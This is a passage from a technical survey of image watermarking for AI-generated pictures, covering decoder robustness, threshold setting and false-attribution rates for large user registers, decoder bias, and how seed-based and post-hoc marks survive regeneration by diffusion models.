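Bistroń and Piotrowski conclude that the decoder needs a way to find the blocks again. Chaban and colleagues' system does this by repeating the same pattern across the image. Its decoder uses a neural network to estimate the picture without the mark and subtracts the estimate, which leaves mostly the mark. It then compares this remainder with shifted copies of itself. From the spacing of the matches, the decoder works out how the image was rotated or stretched, undoes the change, and averages the repeated patterns. Known bits in the pattern show where it starts. Among the systems tested, this one had the lowest average error rate for geometric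 edits. It did worse than the others against filtering and noise because its network had not learned to separate the mark from that damage.

Bistroń and Piotrowski's most surprising result involved compression. They froze an embedder that had been trained without any edits, then trained several decoders to read the same 64-bit marks. Training for all the retrained decoders included blur and colour changes, and for two of them it also included compression.

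| Edit | No edits in training | Blur and colour only | With H.264 video compression | With JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.264, mild | 0.109 | 0.132 | 0.203 | 0.189 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.288 | 0.329 | 0.372 | 0.395 |
| Mild blur | 0.0164 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Black and white specks on 5% of pixels | 0.405 | 0.075 | 0.480 | 0.447 |

The blur results show that the decoders could learn, but training on compressed images made them worse at reading compressed images. It also cancelled the improvement on specks, which no decoder had been trained on. Bistroń and Piotrowski argue that the embedder never learned to put the bits where they would survive compression, so the information is lost before the image reaches the decoder.

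Chunky Seal supports this explanation. Petrov and colleagues trained its embedder together with simulated edits, and its decoder reads 98.35% of 1,024 bits correctly after JPEG compression at quality 50. Bistroń and Piotrowski's 1,024-bit version gets 50% of its bits wrong after the same compression. Chunky Seal is also a far larger model with a different design, so training may not explain the whole difference. Fernandez and colleagues' success in training the decoder further also fits the explanation, because their embedder had learned to withstand compression before they froze it.

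Longer messages also left less room to adjust the strength of the mark. Bistroń and Piotrowski tried six strengths, from half to twice the value used in training, and counted a strength as usable if the error rate on unedited images stayed below about 0.001. Three strengths were usable with 64 bits, two with 256 or 1,024, and one with 16,384. A mark can be too strong as well as too weak, partly because pixel values cannot go below 0 or above 255.

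This rules out a common way to make a mark more robust, which is to increase its strength. With 64 bits, increasing the strength by half reduced the error rate after mild JPEG compression from 0.111 to 0.080 and lowered image quality by 3.5 dB. With 16,384 bits, the same increase made 8% of the bits unreadable before any edit. The limit of 0.001 is strict for a system with error correction, but the result is similar at 0.02, where five settings would be usable with 64 bits and still only one with 16,384.

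Bistroń and Piotrowski's results partly support their claim that the class of distortion matters more than capacity. Halving the brightness caused an error rate of only 0.005 in the 16,384-bit version, while JPEG compression at quality 75 caused an error rate of 0.29 in the 64-bit version. But capacity still matters when the image size is fixed, because more bits mean smaller blocks. After JPEG compression at quality 90, the error rate rose from 0.11 with 64 bits to 0.45 with 16,384.

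The findings about alignment apply to designs that give each bit its own place in the image. The findings about compression apply to designs that freeze the embedder and train the decoder separately. The finding that the range of strengths narrows applies to watermarks whose strength the designer can adjust after training. Bistroń and Piotrowski tested one family of networks at one image size, so the exact numbers would differ for other networks or image sizes.

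### A test protocol

A useful test specifies exactly how severe each edit is. For Gaussian blur, giving the width isn't enough, because the effect also depends on how many pixels the software averages over. Bistroń and Piotrowski found that widening the blur from 1.0 to 2.5 pixels reduced the PSNR by about 1 dB when the software averaged over 3 by 3 pixels, but by more than 4 dB when it averaged over 9 by 9. They therefore report both the settings and the measured change to the picture, and use real compression software. A test should also include edits in sequence, since people often crop a picture before a website compresses it.

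The results should also show how each edit relates to those used in training. Bistroń and Piotrowski separate edits within the training range, edits of a trained type but outside that range, and edits of a type not used in training. For the 96-bit Video Seal, a rotation of 10 degrees is within the range, a rotation of 30 degrees is outside it, and added random noise is a new type. Only edits of a new type test whether the watermark survives changes that its designer did not anticipate.

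The most important result is how often the decoder recovers the whole message. Chaban and colleagues calculate the bit error rate only from images where the decoder returns a message, but their word error rate also counts missing messages as failures. A decoder that read half the images perfectly and returned nothing for the rest would have a bit error rate of zero and a word error rate of 50%. Tests of source identification should count missing and wrong messages separately, because only a wrong message can identify the wrong source.

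An overall average also depends on which edits the tester includes. Chaban and colleagues test 156 settings in 34 families and give every family equal weight, so that ten levels of JPEG compression do not count ten times as much as one flip. The tester still needs to break the average down by edit and by image, and to include the share of images with more errors than the code can correct. The tester can then check whether the failures come from a recognisable kind of image, such as cluttered pictures or flat skies.

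Measuring the rate of wrong messages, like measuring the rate of false alarms, takes a very large sample. If a test on 1,000 independent images produces no wrong messages, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. For a service that decodes a million images a day, that would be about 3,000 wrong messages daily.

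## Setting the matching threshold and calculating the false-attribution rate

After an edit, the string a decoder reads rarely equals any codeword in the provider's register, so the verifier has to decide how many matching bits are enough to name an account. This threshold has to rise with the size of the register, because every extra account adds another opportunity for a chance match.

### Chance matches in an unmarked image

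Suppose that the decoder reads *n* bits from an unmarked image, and that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others. Comparing these bits with one account's codeword is then like tossing *n* coins. The chance of at least *t* matches is the binomial tail

$$P_1 = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{i=t}^{n}\binom{n}{i}.$$

A verifier that searches a register of *N* accounts raises a false alarm if any of them matches. When the matches are independent, the chance of this is

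$$1-(1-P_1)^N \approx N P_1.$$

The product *NP*<sub>1</sub> is an upper limit even when the matches are not independent. *Spread them Apart* (Pautov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation for its watermark, in which each account has its own secret list of pixels to compare.

If a register holds 100 million accounts and the total false-alarm rate must be at most one in a million, *P*<sub>1</sub> can be no more than 10<sup>−14</sup>. A random 48-bit string matches a given codeword exactly with probability 3.6 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, which is low enough. Allowing one error admits another 48 strings and raises the probability to 1.7 × 10<sup>−13</sup>, which is 17 times the limit. All 48 bits therefore have to match.

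| | 48 bits | 100 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches needed for 100 million accounts | 48 | 87 | 189 |
| Errors allowed | 0 | 13 | 67 |
| Total false-alarm rate | 3.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 6.6 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 6.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Rate with one match fewer | 1.7 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| Matches needed for one account chosen in advance | 41 | 74 | 167 |

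The last row applies when other evidence already points to one account and the verifier checks only that account's codeword. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* recommends this kind of check. It needs far fewer matches, but only if the verifier picks the account before reading the mark. A verifier who searches the whole register for the best match and then applies the single-account threshold gets the false-alarm rate of the search.

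The false-alarm rate for one account is easy to confuse with the rate for the whole register, as Pautov and colleagues' settings show. They use 100-bit codewords and accept an image if at most 25 bits are wrong. They also accept it if at least 75 are wrong, because turning a picture into its negative flips every bit. They give the false-alarm rate as one in a million and test with 10,000 accounts. By the binomial formula, the rate is 0.56 in a million for each account and at most about one in 180 for all 10,000 together. To reach one in a million for the whole register, they would have to accept only images with at most 18 or at least 82 wrong bits.

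Longer codewords tolerate a larger share of errors, but each bit is weaker if the visible change to the image stays the same. Suppose an edit flips 2% of the bits in a 48-bit codeword. The spread-spectrum formula predicts that, with the same total strength, the edit would flip 7.7% of 100 bits and 19% of 256 bits. If errors are independent, the true account would still pass the threshold in 38% of images with 48 bits, 98% with 100 bits and 99.9% with 256 bits. Longer codewords therefore match the true account much more often, provided that the watermark loses accuracy no faster than the formula predicts.

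### Codeword distance and misattribution

Misattribution requires a separate calculation, because it depends on how similar the codewords are. Suppose that Carol's codeword differs from Bob's in *d* positions. An error anywhere else lowers Bob's and Carol's scores equally, so only those *d* positions decide between them. If each bit flips with probability *p*, Carol ties with Bob or beats him with probability

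$$P(\text{at least } d/2 \text{ flips among } d \text{ positions}) = \sum_{i \ge d/2}\binom{d}{i}p^i(1-p)^{d-i}.$$

At a 10% error rate, this is 0.5% for an account 8 bits away and less than one in a million for an account 24 bits away.

The same reasoning leads to the rule from Cao and colleagues that a minimum distance *d* guarantees the correction of (*d* − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. The distance a designer can achieve depends on the codeword length and the number of accounts. BCH codes, shortened or extended by a bit to fit the three lengths, have room for 537 million accounts with the distances below.

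| | 48 bits | 100 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest pair among 100 million random codewords | 0 | 11 or 12 | About 64 |
| Closest pair in a BCH code | 8 | 24 | 96 |
| Errors the BCH code is sure to correct | 3 | 11 | 47 |
| Errors the false-alarm threshold allows | 0 | 13 | 67 |
| Stricter condition | False alarms | Codeword distance | Codeword distance |

With 48 bits, the code could correct three errors, but the verifier can't use that ability because accepting strings with up to three errors would produce a false alarm on about one unmarked image in 150. With 100 or 256 bits, the false-alarm threshold allows some strings with more errors than the code is guaranteed to correct.

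If the verifier accepts up to *r* errors, a wrong account can pass only after at least *d* − *r* bits of the true codeword have flipped. With 256 bits, that minimum is 49 flips if the verifier accepts 47 errors, and 76 if it accepts only 20. A stricter threshold therefore protects against misattribution as well as false alarms, but the verifier misses more marks.

These guarantees hold even for the worst possible pattern of errors, which is much rarer than a typical pattern with the same number of errors. If the provider draws every codeword at random, the string decoded from Bob's damaged picture is independent of every other account's codeword. The chance that another account passes the threshold is then at most *NP*<sub>1</sub>, as it is for an unmarked image. A threshold set for one false alarm in a million therefore also limits the chance of misattribution to one in a million, however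 badly the picture is damaged.

That figure is an average over all accounts. If 100 million accounts were assigned random 48-bit codewords, about 18 pairs of accounts would share a codeword, and no decoder could tell the two accounts in a pair apart. A designed code prevents these duplicates, which is the main reason to use one.

A threshold matters even when the codewords are far apart. The system in *TRACEMARK* names the closest of 100 registered users without requiring a minimum number of matches. It identified users almost perfectly after compression or blur, but a verifier that always names the closest user would also name someone for every unmarked photograph.

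### Bounds for any register

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) derive limits on all three rates a provider needs in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*. Let *B* be the number of bits the decoder reads correctly from a user's image, with each bit correct with probability β. Let *a* be the largest number of positions in which the user's codeword agrees with any other user's. Let *F* be the number of matches in an unmarked image if each bit matches with probability ½ + γ, where γ is a limit on the decoder's bias.

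- The true detection rate, at which some account passes the threshold, is at least *P*(*B* ≥ *t*). (Jiang and colleagues add a second term, which is usually tiny.)
- The true attribution rate, at which the verifier names the right user, is at least the chance that *B* ≥ *t* and *B* > (*n* + *a*)/2.
- The false detection rate is at most 1 − (1 − *P*(*F* ≥ *t*))<sup>*N*</sup>.

The condition *B* > (*n* + *a*)/2 is equivalent to the distance rule, which requires fewer errors than half the number of positions where the two codewords differ. If the threshold *t* is higher than (*n* + *a*)/2, any image whose true codeword passes the threshold is attributed to the right user.

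The attribution bound improves as *a* falls, so Jiang and colleagues look for codewords that are as dissimilar as possible. Finding the best one is computationally intractable for a large register. An exact method took more than eight hours to choose 16 codewords. Their approximate method works each time a user registers:

1. Draw a random string and set a limit on how many positions may agree with any existing codeword.
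2. Find the existing codeword that agrees with the string most.
3. If the agreement is over the limit, flip one of the agreeing bits and go back to step 2, with at most eight flips in a row.
4. If no combination of flips works, raise the limit by one and start again.

This takes 24 milliseconds per user, compared with 0.01 for a random string. With 64 bits and 100,000 users, the most similar pair of codewords matched in 47 positions, compared with 56 for random codewords. The minimum distance therefore rose from 8 to 17, and the number of errors the register can always correct rose from three to eight. A 64-bit extended BCH code, an older method, does better without any search. Its 262,144 codewords are at least 22 bits apart, so it can always correct ten errors.

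### Tests with up to a million accounts

Jiang and colleagues tested the 64-bit register on images of 128 by 128 pixels, with 100 images for each user and a threshold of 90%, or 58 matching bits. The verifier correctly attributed more than 94% of each user's unedited images, and fewer than one user in 1,000 had an attribution rate below 98%. The average rate stayed close to 100% as the register grew from 10 to a million users. Longer codewords worked less well with HiDDeN, the learned watermark used in most of the tests. For the 1% of users with the least accurate marks, bit accuracy fell from 97% with 48 bits to 84% with 80.

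The averages changed little under JPEG compression until the quality setting fell below about 40, then dropped sharply. HiDDeN's training had included JPEG compression. In a test at quality 90, the worst-off 1,000 users had higher attribution rates with the dissimilar codewords than with random ones.

For 100 million users, Jiang and colleagues only calculate lower bounds, and only for images that the decoder reads with 99% bit accuracy. They put the true detection and true attribution rates at 99.99% or higher. Their calculation does not include JPEG compression, but the same codewords can be used to calculate the attribution bound at lower accuracies. If compression reduced bit accuracy to 95%, the verifier would name the right user in at least 96% of images. At 90% accuracy, the bound falls to 54%.

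The bound on false detection for 100 million users is 6%, which would be useless for accusing anyone. It assumes that every bit has a five-point bias in the wrong direction. With fair bits, the same threshold gives 0.045%, still 450 times the target of one in a million. Reaching the target with 64 bits takes 61 matches. (The formula also assumes that the provider chooses codewords independently, which the selection method does not do. The simple sum *NP*<sub>1</sub> avoids this assumption and gives 6.2%.)

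*LaWa* (Rezaei, Akbari and colleagues, 2024) inserts a 48-bit message through extra layers in the network that turns a diffusion model's compressed output into pixels. For 100,000 users and a total false-alarm rate of one in a million, the paper gives a threshold of 45. In its main formula, an account matches if *more than* 45 bits agree, which gives a rate of 0.42 in a million. In the appendix, an account matches if *at least* the threshold number of bits agree. Under that rule, a threshold of 45 gives a rate of 6.6 in a million, which exceeds the target.

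The threshold used for a million users is 47 of 48 bits. This is the lowest threshold that works if the rule is "at least 47". If the rule is "more than 47", all 48 bits must match, although 47 would have been enough. With a codeword this short, changing the threshold by one bit near the top of the range changes the false-alarm rate by a factor of between 16 and 49, so a provider has to state which rule it uses.

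Rezaei and colleagues tested 50,000 different messages with two images each. To simulate larger registers, they added users who had made no images. With a million users, the verifier identified the right user for 99% of images, whether the images were unedited, brightened or compressed at JPEG quality 70. The share fell below 70% after cropping, brightening and compression combined, and below 60% after a crop to a tenth of the area.

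The verifier never named the wrong user from the pool of one million. This fits the theory, which predicts about 0.02 wrong names per 100,000 images at a threshold of 47 matching bits. But the result is only weak evidence for the exact rate, because a true rate of three in 100,000 could also have produced no errors.

*MOLM* (2025) also sets a threshold that favors missing a user over naming the wrong one, in a smaller test with 1,000 users and 28-bit codewords. The verifier requires 27 matching bits. It accepted 98.92% of unedited marked images and named the right user for every image it accepted. It raised four false alarms on 20,000 unmarked images. The binomial formula predicts about two, so the difference could easily be chance.

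### When the decoded bits are not fair

A neural decoder can favour zeros in some positions and ones in others, even when the image has no mark. *VideoMarkBench* (2025) avoids assuming an unbiased decoder by having the provider draw the codeword at random. Each bit decoded from an unmarked image then matches the codeword with probability one half, even if the decoder returns only zeros.

As with a fixed spread-spectrum key, this guarantees only the average rate over all the codewords the provider might have drawn, not the rate for the ones it uses. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) gives the example of WavMark, an audio watermark whose decoder is strongly biased towards zeros on unmarked recordings, so the binomial guarantee fails if the chosen message is all zeros.

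A bias does the most harm to an account whose codeword has, in every position, the bit value the decoder outputs more often. The table shows how many times more often an unmarked image would match that account because of the bias, at the thresholds for 100 million accounts.

| Chance that each bit matches | 48 bits | 100 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 11 |
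| 55% | 97 | 1,050 | 65,000 |

False matches increase more for longer codewords because many small advantages add up. Dependence between bits can increase them just as much. In an extreme case, a decoder reads 100 bits as 50 pairs, with both bits in each pair always equal, and one account's codeword has equal bits in the same pairs. An unmarked image would match that account about 2.5 million times as often as the formula predicts.

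If the provider drew the codewords at random, accounts whose codewords go against the bias offset these increases, and the expected total stays the same, but the false accusations fall mainly on a few customers. Suppose every blank page decodes to roughly the same string. That string will probably match nobody, but if it matches Carol's codeword, the verifier will name her for every blank page it checks.

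Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between messages. They tested two image watermarks, Video Seal and Stable Signature, the second of which builds one fixed message into an image generator. For each watermark, they drew 1,000 random messages, set the threshold for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and tested 10,000 unmarked images from each of several collections. The average rate was below 1% for both watermarks, but on the worst collection for each, the rate was above 1.5% for 4.3% of Video Seal's messages and 11.9% of Stable Signature's.

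Adjusting the threshold to a sample of unmarked images did not solve the problem. Dao and colleagues set a separate threshold for each message using 10,000 everyday photographs. Almost every message then stayed within its limit on other photographs from the same collection. They also tested other collections, including chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages. On the worst of these, the share of messages above 1.5% rose to 11.7% for Video Seal and 26.4% for Stable Signature.

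They recommend a stricter threshold that needs no sample. By Markov's inequality, if the average rate over all possible registers is one in 100 million, at most 1% of registers can have a rate above one in a million. A provider that sets its threshold for the lower average can therefore be 99% sure that its own register meets the one-in-a-million target on any given population of images. For 100 million accounts, the threshold is 90 matching bits out of 100, or 193 out of 256. With 48 bits, no threshold is strict enough, because even an exact match is too likely to occur by chance.

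Dao and colleagues use a more cautious version, which requires the chance of drawing a bad register plus the false-alarm rate of a good one to be no more than the target. A target of one in a million would then require 94 matching bits out of 100, or 202 out of 256. In their test, with a single message and a target of 1%, no message had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% on any collection. The Video Seal and Stable Signature decoders each still detected at least 99.9% of marked images.

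Designers can also reduce the bias itself by whitening the decoder. They run it on many unmarked images and record the scores whose signs give the bits. From these they calculate the average score for each bit, μ, and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the scores vary together. They then replace each set of scores *s* with

$$s' = \Sigma^{-1/2}(s-\mu).$$

On those images, the new scores average zero and are uncorrelated. Each new score is a mixture of the old ones, so the designer has to whiten the decoder before training the embedder to work with it. A simpler correction subtracts each score's median, which makes every bit equally likely to be 0 or 1 on the sample but does not remove the correlations.

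Whitened bits can still depend on one another in ways that correlation does not measure. Average scores may also be quite different for X-rays and photographs, so whitening has the same weakness as a threshold fitted to a sample. It makes the binomial formula more accurate but does not guarantee that the formula holds for new kinds of images.

### How many unmarked images a test needs

The formula often works well at moderate false-alarm rates. Abud and colleagues ran TrustMark's 100-bit decoder on 100,000 unmarked photographs, and a statistical test showed that the bits were not perfectly fair and independent. Even so, at false-alarm rates up to 1%, nearly the same share of marked images was detected whether the threshold came from the formula or from the photographs. For a register of 100 million accounts, the calculation relies on a probability of 10<sup>−14</sup> for each account, which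 is too small to check with 100,000 photographs.

Rezaei and colleagues compared the strings from a million unmarked images with 100 random messages. At thresholds above 33 matching bits out of 48, the average false-alarm rate was lower than the formula predicts. The highest threshold in this test was 42, well below the 46 or more that they need to identify users. Averaging across messages would also hide any message with an unusually high rate. They also report a measured rate of 10<sup>−10</sup> at a threshold of 41. That cannot be a direct measurement, because a single false alarm in 100 million comparisons would be a rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>.

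A provider can test its total rate by comparing each unmarked image with its whole register. As with a single pattern, it needs about three million independent images without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a million. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* uses a stricter two-sided interval, which requires 3,688 images for a rate of one in 1,000 and would require about 3.7 million for one in a million.

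A system that meets the target can easily fail this test. With 100 bits and a threshold of 87 matches, the calculated rate is 0.66 in a million, so three million images would produce about two false alarms on average. The chance of seeing none is 14%. Requiring 88 matches reduces the calculated rate to 0.1 in a million and raises the chance of seeing no false alarms to 75%.

Ten crops of one photograph count as little more than one image in such a test, because they tend to produce similar strings. Comparing the same images with more random codewords shows how the matches are distributed, but it doesn't increase the number of images tested. Since the rate can differ so much between photographs and X-rays, testing three million holiday pictures would do little to establish the rate for the screenshots and scanned documents that a verifier may also have to check.

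## Testing what survives when another model regenerates the image

In regeneration, a generative model takes in the marked image and produces a new one with the same scene and composition but new detail. Compression, noise and cropping, by contrast, all leave part of the marked picture in place. Attackers regenerate images to remove watermarks, but regeneration can also happen by accident, because some AI editing tools redraw the whole picture when a user asks for a single change.

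### Why regeneration is different from noise

In Costa's model, the decoder receives the marked image plus noise. The whole watermark is still there, and a decoder can recover it from under strong noise by adding up evidence from many pixels. A regenerated image contains only what the model took from the marked one. If *M* is the message, *R* is what the model retains and *Y* is the new image, then

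$$I(M;Y) \le I(M;R).$$

If what the model retains from the watermarked image does not depend on the message, no decoder can read the message from the new image, however long the codeword is.

This is bad for post-hoc marks, which store their bits in details that viewers don't notice. The model can replace exactly those details, and because it was trained on ordinary pictures, its replacements look like the details of an unmarked picture.

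Squared error also measures the damage poorly. Abud and colleagues found that images regenerated by Black Forest Labs' FLUX model differed considerably from the marked originals, yet scored at or near the top on two automatic measures of how good a picture looks by itself. An attacker who regenerates the image is not bound by the limit on squared error that the classical capacity games impose.

A seed-based mark is more likely to survive. The starting noise influences the shapes and layout of the picture, so a model that preserves the content also preserves some trace of the noise. The trace disappears if the attacker keeps only a written description of the picture and generates a new one from that.

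### Writing bits into the signs of the starting noise

Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image called a latent. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model, the latent of a 512-by-512 picture has 16,384 numbers. The model normally draws the starting values from a bell curve with mean zero, so each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Gaussian Shading, which Yang, Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, uses these signs to carry the message:

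1. The provider takes a payload of 256 bits and repeats each bit 64 times, which fills all 16,384 positions.
2. It encrypts the repeated bits with the key, so that they look like coin flips.
3. For each position, it draws a random size from the bell curve. It makes the value positive if the encrypted bit is one and negative if it is zero.
4. The model turns this noise into an image in the usual way.

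Because the encrypted bits look random, the result looks like ordinary starting noise, and image quality does not drop. To read the message, the decoder compresses the image into a latent and runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise. It then takes the sign of each value, decrypts the signs with the key, and recovers each bit by majority vote over its 64 copies.

The decoder doesn't need an exact estimate. If a starting value was +1.4 and the estimate is +0.3, the sign is still right. If the estimated and true values follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ, the share of wrong signs is

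$$p = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, a third of the signs are wrong, but the vote still gets 99.7% of the payload bits right.

The scheme's weakness is that if the provider uses the same key and encryption settings for all of Bob's images, they all start from noise with the same signs. His images will then vary less, and someone who collects many of them may notice the pattern.

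Gunn, Zhao and Song avoid this with a pseudorandom code (PRC). The key defines many secret parity checks, each testing whether the bits at a few positions in the codeword add up to an even number. For every image, the encoder mixes the payload with fresh random bits to produce a different codeword that satisfies nearly all the checks. The codeword sets the signs of the starting noise, as in Gaussian Shading. Under the scheme's cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly tell these codewords from random bits, even with many images to compare.

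The PRC decoder also estimates the starting noise and takes the signs, then counts how many checks hold. Random signs satisfy about half of them, so a share well above half reveals the mark, and the decoder can use the checks to correct errors and extract the payload. But a single wrong sign breaks a check. If each check covers three positions, the share that holds is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[1 + (1-2p)^3\right],$$

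which falls quickly as errors increase:

| Correlation of estimated and true noise | Wrong signs | Gaussian Shading: wrong payload bits after the vote | PRC: checks that hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | Almost none | 60% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.3% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6% | 50.4% |

With 10,000 checks, the share varies by about half a percentage point by chance, so a detector could recognise 52% as a mark, but not 50.4%.

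A comparison in *CLaW* fits this pattern. After a mild regeneration of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the reported scores imply that the detector found Gaussian Shading in every image and PRC in about 60%. For images from FLUX.1, the figures were 98% for Gaussian Shading and zero for PRC.

A mark that survives regeneration can still fail under other distortions. In the same comparison, a modest crop followed by resizing reduced detection of both marks to zero, because the decoder then read each value from the wrong position. Detection also depends on which model generated the image. After JPEG compression, the detector found about 59% of PRC marks in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, but only 12% in images from FLUX.1.

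### The WARP benchmark

The widest comparison is *WARP*, in which Abud and colleagues tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks. Twenty-six of the watermarks were post-hoc and six were built into the generation process, with payloads ranging from zero to 1,024 bits. The attacks fell into four groups: ordinary distortions, regeneration, methods for removing hidden disturbances from images, and methods aimed specifically at watermarks. The main tests used 1,000 images from a collection of photographs and 1,000 from a collection of AI-generated pictures.

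The main metric is the share of marked images that the detector finds when its threshold allows one false alarm in 10,000 unmarked images. For a multi-bit mark, the detector compares the decoded bits with the embedded message, and the binomial formula determines how many must match.

No watermark withstood every attack. Many recent ones tolerated moderate compression, blur and small crops, but a 30-degree rotation defeated many of those. Regeneration did the most damage to post-hoc marks, and the versions that used FLUX were among the most destructive attacks in the benchmark. Gaussian Shading held up much better, as did MaXsive, a seed-based mark without a payload. But writing a mark into the noise did not guarantee robustness, as METR, a seed-based mark with ten bits, had limited robustness overall.

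Larger images gave little protection against regeneration. Across 24 multi-bit post-hoc watermarks, the average bit error rate after regeneration fell only from 0.37 on the smallest images to 0.31 on the largest. After JPEG compression at quality 50, it fell from 0.20 to 0.07. Many decoders shrink the image before reading it, which averages away fine damage.

Longer messages helped only up to a point. Chunky Seal, with 1,024 bits, was no more robust than Video Seal or its successor PixelSeal, which have 256, even though longer messages can pass the threshold with a larger share of their bits wrong. By the binomial formula, the limit is 13% for a 30-bit message, 38% for a 256-bit message and 44% for a 1,024-bit message. Chunky Seal's individual bits must therefore have failed more often than those of the other two.

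Passing this threshold also doesn't mean the source can be identified. With 38% of 256 bits wrong, or 44% of 1,024, even an ideal code could recover only 10 or 11 bits of payload, and identifying one of a billion accounts takes 30. Checking an image against many accounts also requires a much lower false-alarm rate for each account. Averaged over all the attacks, detection of HiDDeN's 30-bit mark fell from 82% when the threshold allowed one false alarm in ten to 1% when it allowed one in 100 million. Even at that stricter rate, only 100 accounts could be checked if the total false-alarm rate has to stay within one in a million.

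Abud and colleagues separately tested writing a second watermark over the first. Applying the same post-hoc method twice usually erased the original message, although with keyed methods the message could survive if the second watermark used a different key. Adding a post-hoc watermark had almost no effect on watermarks built in during generation.

### Whole messages after regeneration

Three papers from 2026 measure the message as well as its presence.

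| Mark | Payload | Model that regenerated the image | Milder regeneration | Stronger regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign clamping | 32 bits | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Whole message correct in 94.6% of images | 55.4% of images |
| Sign clamping | 128 bits | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| BiSLW | Apparently 32 bits | The generator used for the mark | 4% of bits wrong | 8% of bits wrong |
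| CLaW, on Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 48 bits | Not named | 6.0% of bits wrong | Not tested |
| CLaW, on FLUX.1 | 48 bits | Not named | 8.2% of bits wrong | Not tested |

*Attack-Resilient Multi-Bit Image Watermarking Framework via Latent Coordinate Sign Clamping*, by Beheshti and Xu, describes sign clamping, which marks a finished picture by changing the starting noise that would generate it. The embedder runs Stable Diffusion 2.1 backwards to find this noise. It sets about 2% of the noise values to +3 or −3, with signs that represent the codeword, and then adjusts the other values until the resulting picture resembles the original. Each user's secret key determines which positions carry the message.

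The method shows that a mark added to a finished image can survive regeneration. But storing the mark in the noise is not enough to ensure this. ZoDiac, an older mark without a payload, is also stored in the noise of existing images, and the same two regenerations reduced its detection rate to 18% and 6%. The ZoDiac paper had reported 98.8% against an earlier regeneration method, so a good result against one attack may not hold against a better one.

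Sign clamping lowers image quality. Its average PSNR is 28.8 dB, so the squared change is about 21 times as large as at 42 dB.

The improved decoder, which flips doubtful bits before correcting errors, also makes false matches more likely. The code for the 32-bit message has 63 bits and corrects up to five errors. If the decoder reads random bits from an unmarked image, the chance of matching one given account is about 8 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. Trying every combination of flips for the seven least certain bits raises that chance to as much as 6 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. For a register of a million accounts, the chance of matching any account could rise from just under one in a million to about one in 17,000.

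Beheshti and Xu found the 128-bit version almost as robust as the 32-bit one under ordinary edits. It would probably do somewhat worse than the 32-bit version after regeneration, because it stores four copies of each embedded bit instead of five, and its code corrects errors in 7.1% of the bits instead of 7.9%.

*BiSLW* (Pandit, 2026) adds its mark to the latent after denoising, before the model converts it to pixels. It splits the latent into low frequencies, which carry layout, and high frequencies, which carry texture. It writes the same message into both and averages the two readings. Pandit trained it on simulated regenerations like those in the test, so the test does not show how well the message survives a kind of regeneration it was not trained on.

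BiSLW has no error correction, so one wrong bit corrupts the message. At bit accuracies of 96% after the milder regeneration and 92% after the stronger one, a 32-bit message would survive intact in 27% and 7% of images, respectively, if errors are independent. With ideal error-correcting codes, the 32 embedded bits could carry payloads of about 24 and 19 bits. Pandit also tested messages of up to 128 bits, but only under ordinary edits. With all of those edits combined, bit accuracy fell from 98% at 32 bits to 87% at 128, but the ideal payload still rose from about 27 bits to 57.

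CLaW adds its mark during the last tenth of the generation process. A neural network reads the bits directly from the image, without running the generation process backward. The mark survives cropping. In the regeneration test, the reported scores imply that the detector found the mark in 95% of images from each generator.

*CLaW* also reports a test without regeneration, using a million registered users. When the verifier required 44 of 48 bits to match, it named someone for 0.05% of unmarked images and identified the right user for 98.5% of marked ones. Requiring 45 reduced these rates to 0.01% and 97.3%. The binomial formula predicts false-alarm rates of 0.08% and 0.007%, which roughly match the measured ones.

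Combining this test with the error rates after regeneration shows how much depends on the threshold. The percentages for marked images assume independent errors.

| Matching bits required, out of 48 | Calculated false-alarm rate, million users | Right user passes, Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Right user passes, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 in 1,300 | 84% | 64% |
| 45 | 1 in 15,000 | 67% | 44% |
| 47 | 1 in 5.7 million | 21% | 9% |

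To keep false alarms below one in a million, a verifier needs 47 matching bits. It would therefore miss most of these pictures, even though the regeneration was mild and more than 90% of the bits were correct.

### How capacity falls with each pass

Jeon, Lee and Lim, in *On the Information-Theoretic Limits of Latent-Space Watermarking Through Pretrained Generators*, calculate what happens when an attacker passes an image through the same generator again and again. They model each value in the output as

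$$X = aS + U + Z.$$

*S* is the context, such as what the prompt asks for, and the constant *a* sets its effect. The provider chooses the latent value *U*, with variance σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup>, to carry the mark. The generator adds fresh noise *Z*, with variance σ<sub>Z</sub><sup>2</sup>. Without the context's effect, the output has variance σ<sup>2</sup> = σ<sub>U</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>Z</sub><sup>2</sup>.

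Each pass multiplies this remaining part by a factor β, between 0 and 1, and adds enough new noise to bring the variance back to σ<sup>2</sup>. The regenerated values are therefore statistically the same as ordinary output, but less and less of *U* remains. After *L* passes, the capacity in bits per value is

$$C_L = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 - \beta^{2L}\sigma_U^2\left(1-2^{-2R_k}\right)},$$

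where *R*<sub>k</sub> is the number of secret key bits available per value. Without a key, the capacity is zero, because the marked output must have exactly the same statistics for every message.

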